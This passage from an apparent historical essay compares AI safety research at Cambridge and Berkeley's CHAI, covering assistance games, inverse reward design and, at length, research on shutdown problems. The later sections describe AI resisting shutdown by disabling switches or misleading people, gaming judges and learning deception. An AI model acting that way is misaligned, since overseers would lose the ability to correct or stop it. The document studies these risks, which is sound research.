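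Several benchmarks did not measure what their designers intended. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required many other abilities, and some tests of reasoning about time contained almost no hard questions. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the latter.

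The researchers also trained a simple statistical program to predict, from the 19 ratings alone, whether a model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a language model trained on the text of the questions and with a program that used a numerical summary of the words. The table gives the average scores, weighted towards the more accurate models. A score of 1 means the predictor always ranks questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

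| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings helped most where prediction was hardest, and the program that used them trained in four seconds, compared with 300 hours for the language model. But the advantage on new benchmarks was smaller than average for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, at only 0.710 to 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Models have improved greatly since the study, so the method needs harder questions before it can be relied on for the systems that matter most to AI risk. It also measures a model's abilities but not its tendencies, such as whether it deceives people, and the researchers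 suggest adding scales for those.

Computer scientists have already used 16 of the scales in *Scales++* (2025) to choose small sets of test questions, so that evaluating a model takes less computing. Sources differ on who deserves credit for the original study. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes it as led by Cambridge, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents it as the work of Microsoft researchers with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Seven of the study's authors listed CFI among their affiliations, some alongside Microsoft or Valencia.

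### Did the humanities host push the work towards governance?

Most of the AI work at both centres was about policy and ethics, and very little of it produced new algorithms. One possible reason is that neither of the departments behind the centres, Philosophy and History and Philosophy of Science, trains people to build neural networks. Researchers at CSER and CFI could help supervise the two departments' doctoral students, who numbered more than 75 around 2020, but the centres had no equivalent of Russell's doctoral students at Berkeley.

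The REF gave Cambridge a further reason to favour research led by philosophers. Cambridge submitted six case studies to the Philosophy panel, which also received Oxford's case on alignment, and two of the six were about CSER and CFI. In the one on AI, Cambridge stressed that philosophers had led or carried out all the underlying research. But that case study includes the Animal-AI Olympics, so a technical project could count if a philosopher ran it. The panel's rules seem to have affected how Cambridge described its research more than what research it did.

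Money and contracts probably mattered more. Both centres hired wherever they could find a grant, and most of their researchers had fixed-term contracts or posts that would end with the funding. The centres advised junior staff to keep publishing in the leading journals of their original disciplines in case they had to return to them. Two philosophers benefited from this advice and won tenure-track posts at Exeter and Toronto. But the advice made it risky for anyone to spend years on a problem that no established discipline recognised. It did not favour governance as such, since a computer scientist following it would have published at the machine learning conferences.

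CFI's original plan is also evidence against explaining its research by its host alone. Price described ten early projects, including technical ones on aligning AI with human values and making machine learning systems interpretable. CFI had Russell at Berkeley and Shanahan at Imperial as partners, so it did not need to build a large machine learning group in Cambridge, which may be why it never did. FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments outside philosophy, but Hernández-Orallo is now a research professor at Cambridge as well as CFI's director of research.

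The argument for involving many disciplines is that some of this work would have been worse without them. Brundage and colleagues took their model for debating openness partly from biology, where scientists had argued over whether to publish experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Conservation researchers in CSER's building had a method for spotting emerging threats, which CSER adapted. The General Scales draw on human psychology and the study of animal minds, and a laboratory interested only in higher benchmark scores would have had less reason to consult either. The University of Cambridge argued that no single discipline, or fixed group of disciplines, could manage technological risk.

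Breadth also limited depth, because a centre with around 20 researchers cannot cover pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI in much detail. Tallinn said at the anniversary panel that the field still needed more "research muscle". I think being based in the humanities explains whom the centres trained and which careers they could offer better than it explains their choice of subjects, since the founders had wanted breadth and influence on policy from the start. The university itself did not prevent technical alignment research, which David Krueger's group later pursued in the engineering department.

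## Berkeley puts the subject inside a computer science department, 2016 to 2026

Stuart Russell spent the first half of his career making machines more capable. He studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, and then joined the Berkeley faculty. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,500 colleges and universities use, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. Around 2013 he became preoccupied with what would happen if his field succeeded.

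According to *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, an answer came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. He was on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should support moments like that one. Such moments are hard to describe, and even harder to specify in a program's objective.

Russell had spent years on machines that infer objectives from behaviour before he began to worry that people could not state their objectives properly, so he already had part of the method. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores what happens, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In 1998 Russell described the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what reward that person is pursuing. He and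 Andrew Ng developed the idea in a paper in 2000.

His colleagues had practical reasons to care about the same problem, since a robot that understands what people want is useful whether or not AI threatens human extinction. Pieter Abbeel, at Berkeley since 2008, had used algorithms that learn from demonstrations to teach helicopters aerobatics that only exceptional human pilots can perform. Anca Dragan, a roboticist, had studied how a robot should move so that a person watching can tell what it is about to do. She also helped found BAIR, the machine learning laboratory that CHAI joined.

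Seven of CHAI's eight founding investigators were computer scientists, at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and the eighth was the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Open Philanthropy, explaining its founding grant in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), wrote that Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. His seniority makes it hard to credit the department alone for the centre, because a tenured professor can change his subject without an appointment panel's approval, and students and colleagues may follow him for his reputation. Even so, Open Philanthropy saw only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

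### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Bostrom had left open how to get the right goals into a machine. Four years after his paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposed a mathematical definition of the problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student advised by his three coauthors. They presented the paper at NeurIPS.

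In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine could watch people, learn their reward and pursue it. One flaw Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out is that the machine would adopt that reward as its own, so a robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that the person wants coffee would want coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever it turns out to be.

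The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person is acting as efficiently as possible, and efficient action can teach the robot poorly. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee does not show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat. The robot would learn more if the person stopped to explain and it could ask questions.

They therefore described the problem as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Formally, the game is the list ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The table explains each part with the paper's example, in which a robot helps someone make office supplies.

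| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | New items join the stock with certainty |
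| Θ | Possible preferences; only the human knows the true one, θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward that both players receive | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and preference | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | A discount on later rewards | None; both rounds count equally |

In each round both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Each follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what that player has seen so far. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of γᵗR(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) over all rounds t. Because both receive the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so programmers don't have to add either as a separate goal.

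### Why the human should teach

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The human acts in the first round and the robot in the second. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.

A robot that expects expert behaviour will conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5. Every value in that range is equally likely, so the average is 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot does best by acting as though θ equalled that average. At 0.25, ninety staples would be worth 67.5 and fifty of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes ninety staples. Their true value is 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, which is less than 50.

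| Human makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.10 in the second. Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), while 51 of each item are always worth 51, so the two options are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. The human should make one of each when θ is between that value and 51/92, or about 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. This is a problem for anyone designing a robot that learns from demonstrations, because experienced users have a reason to break the assumption it relies on.

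Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated robot navigating a grid where some places were worth more than others. The expert demonstration was a path straight to the best place, where it stayed, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration was a path through both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, teaching did better than expert demonstration on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by misjudging the preferences. Because a computer program played the human, the test showed that teaching would help if people did it well, but not whether they would.

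Problems in which two players hold different private information are generally extremely hard to compute. In the paper's game the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could convert it into a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see everything. The conversion makes the problem exponentially easier, though still hard. It also assumes that the human and robot can agree on a perfect plan beforehand, which the paper describes as "clearly infeasible in reality".

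### Real people and imperfect teachers

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) questions whether optimal teaching is practical, because the person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and simply doing the task may be easier.

At Berkeley, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) drew on cognitive science to model a person who tries to be instructive without being perfectly rational, and a robot that interprets the person's actions as lessons. Vael Gates was a student of Griffiths, the psychologist among the founders. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared two mistakes a robot can make: reading lessons into the actions of someone who isn't teaching, and taking a teacher's actions at face value. Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff,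 a robot does better making the second mistake than the first. When a designer doesn't know whether the robot's users will be teaching it, that is a reason to prefer the simpler assumption that they won't.

### Inverse reward design

Many programmers will still write a reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the machine treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in the training situations they have in mind, but in a new situation the same reward may lead to something they would hate.

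Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises crossing flower beds. The reward includes no penalty for ice because the designer never thought of it. When the robot encounters ice, it should estimate how likely the designer was to write this reward under each possible set of true preferences. Because the training situations contained no ice, a designer who did not mind ice would have written the same reward as one who wanted the robot to avoid it. The robot can't determine from the reward which preference the designer holds, so a cautious planner takes a longer route that avoids the ice.

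The calculation assumes that the written reward works nearly as well as possible in training, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues explain in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), and it needs a list of possible true rewards with a probability for each. If the designer's real preferences are missing from the list, the robot may be cautious about the wrong things. Russell later called such errors "somewhat inevitable". DeepMind researchers wrote in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that the approach was promising for avoiding side effects "on toy problems", which was as far as it had got.

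### A strategy aimed at the mainstream

In 2020 Russell set out CHAI's strategy in a report on its first four years. He wanted to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have supplied in full. In his new model, the machine's objective is to bring about the future people prefer, but it is uncertain what they prefer and learns about this from their behaviour. Under some assumptions, such a machine will therefore let people switch it off.

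Russell wrote that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". CHAI therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, and did not confine itself to what he called "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". One of its four goals for influencing other researchers was "legitimacy building". Its members would say openly in papers and talks that they wanted to reduce the risks from AI, to make it easier for others to publish and apply for grants on the subject.

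The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper followed this approach before Russell wrote it down. Its introduction cites *Superintelligence* on the long-term future of humanity and, in the same sentence, moves to the design of useful robots. A reviewer who cared only about robots could judge the theorems and the experiment without taking a position on Bostrom's arguments.

Russell also had his textbook, whose fourth edition (2020) describes the dangers of the standard model and includes most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) made the case to general readers, but the textbook may matter more to the discipline because students read it before they choose a specialism. Neither Oxford nor Cambridge had a comparable way to put AI risk into an ordinary computer science degree.

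Russell thought the conference papers had helped make AI safety a respectable field, but he was reporting on his own centre, CHAI, and the number of papers cannot show whether he was right. He reported that CHAI's researchers published 54 papers between July 2020 and December 2021. His count of 32 for the year to April 2023 included only papers by student researchers, so the two figures do not show whether output rose or fell.

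### Training doctoral students

CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2020. Several of its investigators sat on BAIR's admissions committee, which noticed that more and more applicants were mentioning CHAI, and a record six new doctoral students joined that autumn. FHI's scholarship holders had needed a place in some other department, but CHAI's investigators helped choose the students BAIR admitted.

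Courses also drew in students who had come to Berkeley for other reasons. Russell and Dragan taught one on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, which helped to interest Jaime Fisac, who was working on the safety of robots and drones. Rohin Shah began a doctorate on programming languages and switched to AI safety in 2017. Students who switched like this could stay in the same degree and department, so they lost little if their interest faded.

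CHAI's *Our People*, a staff list, names 15 former doctoral students among the centre's alumni. Their careers divide as follows:

| Where they went | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | 3 | Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford; Jaime Fisac, Princeton; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT |
| AI laboratories at large companies | 5 | Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind; Sam Toyer, OpenAI |
| AI safety organisations | 5 | Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety; Adam Gleave, FAR.ai |
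| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach, Cruise |

The list omits at least one professor, Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon. It also uses a loose definition of alumnus. Sadigh finished her doctorate in 2017, only a year after CHAI opened, and was a member of another professor's laboratory who became connected to CHAI by collaborating with Dragan. She would probably have become a professor without CHAI. Hadfield-Menell is a clearer case because he became known for his work on the centre's central idea. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person to win a faculty post at a major university after giving a job talk on misaligned AI and the new model.

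Professors can then train students of their own. Sadigh supervised Erdem Bıyık's doctorate at Stanford. Bıyık then held a postdoctoral post at CHAI and became a professor at the University of Southern California. Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum at MIT, and Yocum began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. These numbers are small, but a centre that cannot admit doctoral students or place them in faculty jobs would struggle to start such a line of teachers and students.

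### A logic theorem and a course with philosophers

Some of CHAI's work was far from robotics. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, proved a theorem about cooperation, finishing work he had begun at MIRI, the independent institute where Yudkowsky worked. The theorem concerns two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This seems to lead to an endless regress, since each proof depends on the other.

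Löb's theorem, a result in logic, offers a solution. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. When the statement is that both programs will cooperate, each can find the proof it needs. Real computers can't search for proofs forever, so Critch proved a version for programs with limited resources. If the developers of powerful AI systems in rival countries could inspect one another's code, such a result might help explain when the systems could trust each other.

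MIRI had conjectured the result, but making it rigorous enough for peer review was difficult. Critch developed the formal version at MIRI and saw it through review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. The episode suggests that a university post helped an idea from outside academia gain academic standing. It is weaker evidence for the value of a computer science department in particular, since philosophers also read and write for that journal, and Critch did the mathematics at both MIRI and CHAI.

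Russell also needed philosophers once his model had to cover more than one person. A machine that serves millions of people must weigh conflicting preferences, and computer scientists have no special authority on how to do so. In spring 2020 he taught a graduate course, Foundations for Beneficial AI, with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. CHAI's researchers had already extended a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' interests. Their version allows members to differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences.

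Buchak and Holliday are both CHAI affiliates, but their posts were in philosophy. CFI had made a similar arrangement when it took Russell, a computer scientist, as a partner. Each centre could draw on the other discipline for a course or project while its host continued to appoint and train people in the usual way.

### The problem of scale

For years nobody could solve a large assistance game, which was a serious weakness in assistance games as a plan for controlling advanced AI. Earlier studies mostly used small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Meanwhile companies trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. By 2025 this method and its variants dominated the training of AI assistants, and CHAI's own researchers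 described assistance games as "poorly studied".

Russell's model predicts a flaw in the rival method, which trains AI systems on human ratings. People can give high ratings to answers that fool them, so training may reward deception. Raters also usually judge one reply at a time, so training does little to encourage a system to ask what the user meant. These problems are a reason to look for a better method, but a company with a product to release would want evidence that assistance games could work at a useful scale.

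In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point when either makes a mistake.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because it did not know the plan and placed most of its early blocks wrongly. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and the training, it built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warned could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building.

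Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to be given the rules and the winning condition, but in an assistance game both the reward and the next state depend on a person's hidden plan. They therefore trained a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. AssistanceZero uses those predictions to look ahead and choose its actions.

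The assistant also needed a realistic simulated human to practise with. The five people the researchers recorded had completed 42% of a house on average after five minutes. In the same time, simulated humans that built as efficiently as possible completed about 96%, those that imitated the recordings completed 18% at best, and those that combined imitation with planning completed 44%. This bears on the original theory because a robot trained to help a perfectly rational human would be learning from behaviour that real people don't show.

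Laidlaw and colleagues used that simulated human to compare their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a language model predicts text. The researchers trained the other further on recordings of a skilled human assistant, a stage that companies also use for chatbots.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
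|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players then built the same house alone and with different assistants, in random order. They rated the assistance-game program 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the one trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that the assistance-game program learned from corrections. If a player removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, that program removed the rest of the extra row.

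This answers the claim that large assistance games are impossible to solve, but it doesn't show that they are the best way to train a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their program with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply because a rater can't easily say whether a single step to the left was helpful. The experimenters could also calculate the reward exactly because they had the plan of every house, whereas nobody has a comparable description of what humanity wants.

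Laidlaw and colleagues suggested how to extend the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This training would encourage the assistant to ask questions. But the judge's verdict would become a fixed objective of the kind Russell warns about, and a capable assistant might learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task. A coding assistant could be safer in this respect, because hidden tests that a program either passes or fails could serve as the judge.

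### Do selective conferences favour tractable fragments?

CHAI's publishing strategy may have limited its work on AI risk. Conference reviewers want a result they can check in a few pages, which favours problems small enough to solve. It is easier to write a good paper about one human and one robot with the same reward than about a world of competing companies, careless users and many AI systems, though the danger may lie in the latter. Some of the papers on Russell's list for 2022–23 concern general questions in machine learning, such as how to learn from a fixed set of past data, and could have come from any strong laboratory.

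The centre's record partly supports this objection. Its broadest study of extinction risk, by Critch and David Krueger, appeared in 2020 as a separate report covering 29 areas of research. They argued that an AI system might threaten human existence well before it was superintelligent, and that researchers had neglected the dangers of interactions among many independent systems. Russell then made such interactions a significant part of CHAI's plans, so the conferences did not prevent its members from thinking about the larger problem, though they did affect where members could publish the result.

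Fragmentary results also have value. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues at CHAI showed that programs trained to control simulated bodies, which had seemed robust in other tests, could fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. The later attack on Go programs showed the same weakness in a system far better than any human player. Both papers give a sceptical engineer a specific reason to doubt that good test results mean a system is safe, which Bostrom had argued without an experiment. Neither proves that advanced AI will escape human control. Russell conceded in 2020 that the new model was only in its first phase and that many problems remained open.

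### CHAI in 2026

CHAI held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 at Asilomar, California. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) suggested fifteen areas for posters, one of which covered both assistance games and human-AI collaboration. The others included language model safety, interpretability, formal verification and AI governance. CHAI's staff list still has at least 19 doctoral students, although some entries are years out of date. Newer faculty members include Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who mainly research health, inequality and human behaviour.

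Although the centre was in a computer science department, most of its support in 2020 came from donors, and it held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation, employs Russell's executive assistant. Some projects also drew on ordinary science funding. DARPA, the American defence research agency, helped fund the 2016 paper, and the National Science Foundation helped fund *AssistanceZero*.

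In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information. InternetUA reported from the same interview that he thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a one-time step before leaving a system to run by itself. Fixed objectives had worked in laboratories, he said, because a robot told to go to the lift could do little else. His alternative still depends on machines that keep learning what people want while in use. His centre's largest published test of that idea uses a program that helps people build houses out of blocks.

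## One problem in two disciplines: getting a machine to accept being switched off, 2010 to 2026

An ordinary machine stops when someone cuts the power, but a sufficiently capable one might prevent this. Bostrom's argument about self-preservation applies here, because a machine can't pursue its goal once it is off. In Russell's version, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine could resist shutdown without fearing death, as long as it recognized that someone might press the switch and had a way to prevent that, such as disabling the switch or misleading the person beside it.

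Researchers in philosophy and computer science have both tried to design a machine with no incentive to resist being switched off, and they have often responded to each other. Their work on this problem allows a closer comparison of the two disciplines than the centres' general output does.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed leaving the AI's goals alone but making it indifferent to whether the explosives went off. Seizing the detonator would then be an extra step that might fail and would gain the AI nothing.

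A utility function gives every possible world a number for how good it is by the machine's standards. Let u be the machine's utility function, and let a chance event decide whether the explosives go off. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to that event. Call those with an explosion E₁ and those without one E₀, and write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the machine's average utility in each group. Armstrong kept u in the worlds without an explosion, and in each world ω with one he replaced it with

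v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If the machine's expected utility is 100 when it keeps running and zero when it is destroyed, the designers add 100 to its utility in every world where the explosives go off. Armstrong proved that such a machine makes the same decisions before the event, whatever the probability of an explosion.

He wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the machine could not alter. If the machine worked out in advance that one outcome was impossible, the correction might require dividing zero by zero. He was more worried about machines that rewrite themselves. He expected an indifferent machine to keep the correction when it changed its other goals, but conceded that this was "not automatically true" and that the machine might undermine the purpose of the correction in other ways. The method also requires a utility function that designers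 can open and edit.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned Armstrong's device into a wider research problem. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Armstrong was one of the paper's four authors, and the other three worked at MIRI. MIRI announced the work as a new problem area in *New paper* (2014), three months before the paper appeared at a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference.

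Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. As long as no one presses the button, the machine should pursue its normal goal.

The simplest approach is to give the machine a fixed reward for shutting down once someone presses the button. Suppose its normal work is worth 10. If shutting down is worth only 4, the machine has an incentive to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it has an incentive to get the button pressed, and a machine that cannot reach the button might do something alarming so that its programmers press it. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the machine's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, for example, continuing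 becomes worth more than shutting down.

Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on Armstrong's correction, which keeps the two sides equal as circumstances change. In their model the machine takes an action a₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It follows its normal utility Uₙ if nobody has pressed the button, and a shutdown utility Uₛ plus a correction f(a₁) if someone has, where

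f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁] − E[Uₛ | pressed; a₁].

The machine shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it will not give up anything just to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues proved that, before it observes whether the button has been pressed, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it.

That causes two failures. If the machine were writing software to control heavy equipment on a building site, making the equipment stop safely when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. The machine will not make that effort, however badly Uₛ rates a runaway crane, because the correction fully offsets the loss.

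The other failure involves a coin toss worth 10 to the machine on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose the machine first builds a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so a machine that assumes nobody will press the button values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues compared the mistake to one philosophers had long discussed. David Lewis had criticised a rival theory of rational choice for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

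They also rejected two obvious alternatives. A penalty for deceiving programmers would give the machine a reason to look for deceptions the penalty did not cover. Making the machine uncertain about its goal would help only if the programmers had correctly described how it should resolve the uncertainty. Otherwise, a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. They found no solution and suggested that researchers might have to give up utility maximisation.

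### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong moved the problem from machines that reason about their utility to machines that learn by trial and error. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more, which earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. The robot then loses the reward for fetching boxes, so it may learn to stay inside, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

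"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own rule for choosing actions, rather than as part of the world the robot is learning about. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

A small example shows how learning can go wrong. A robot can earn 0.9 at each step by staying in one room, or 1 by also using a second room. If each later reward counts half as much as the one before, staying in one room is worth 1.8 in total and using both is worth 2. If an operator interrupts the robot on at least half its visits to the second room, and it earns nothing on those steps, the two-room plan is worth 1.75 or less. A robot that takes the interruptions into account will then stay in the first room permanently.

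Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After every step they move the score towards the reward r plus a discounted estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ the discount factor and s′ the new situation. In Q-learning, the estimate uses the best action available in s′, whatever the robot does there. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the robot takes next, including one the operator forces on it.

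Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa gives a low score to places where interruptions happen, so the robot learns to avoid them. A small change fixes this. During an interruption, the algorithm updates its score with an action drawn from the robot's own rule instead of the forced action. The proofs assume that the robot can return to every situation and try every action without limit. Interruptions must therefore happen at random at first and become near certain only gradually, or the robot would explore too little.

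They proved a similar result for an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but that can cope with every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it expected to lose reward, but it shows only that one such agent need not resist. They also assumed that the operator had written a correct reward function, whereas Armstrong's detonator was meant for a machine whose goals might be wrong. They did not know whether policy search methods, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly instead of scoring each action, could be made safe as easily.

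### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, built on their earlier assistance game. They presented it in 2017 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

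Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +40 to the person with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who never errs will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 12 more than acting at once, which equals the expected harm the person prevents (0.4 × 30).

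Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 30 × e = 24 − 36e.

This exceeds 12 only when e is below one third. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot does better by acting without permission, for example by disabling the switch.

The result also depends on how confident the robot is that the action is good. Only that confidence varies in the table, with the two payoffs kept the same as before.

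| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 24 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 33 | 36 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 39.3 | 39.6 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off. If the person judges perfectly, the robot expects a payoff of 40 whether it acts or waits, and any chance that the person will make a mistake makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general results. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot believes it knows exactly what the person wants, waiting is optimal only if the person is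 perfectly rational.

That is sometimes the right behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making every machine very uncertain, because such a machine cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In their calculations, more uncertainty past a certain point made the machine less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

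### Wrong prior beliefs

Whether the robot defers when it should depends on the beliefs its programmers gave it. Suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40, but a programming mistake makes the robot 99% sure that the action is good. The person errs 5% of the time, so waiting is really worth 22.2 and acting is worth 12. The robot calculates that waiting is worth about 37.6 and acting is worth 39.3, so it acts, and does harm four times in ten. This robot has the least reason to respect an off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need one.

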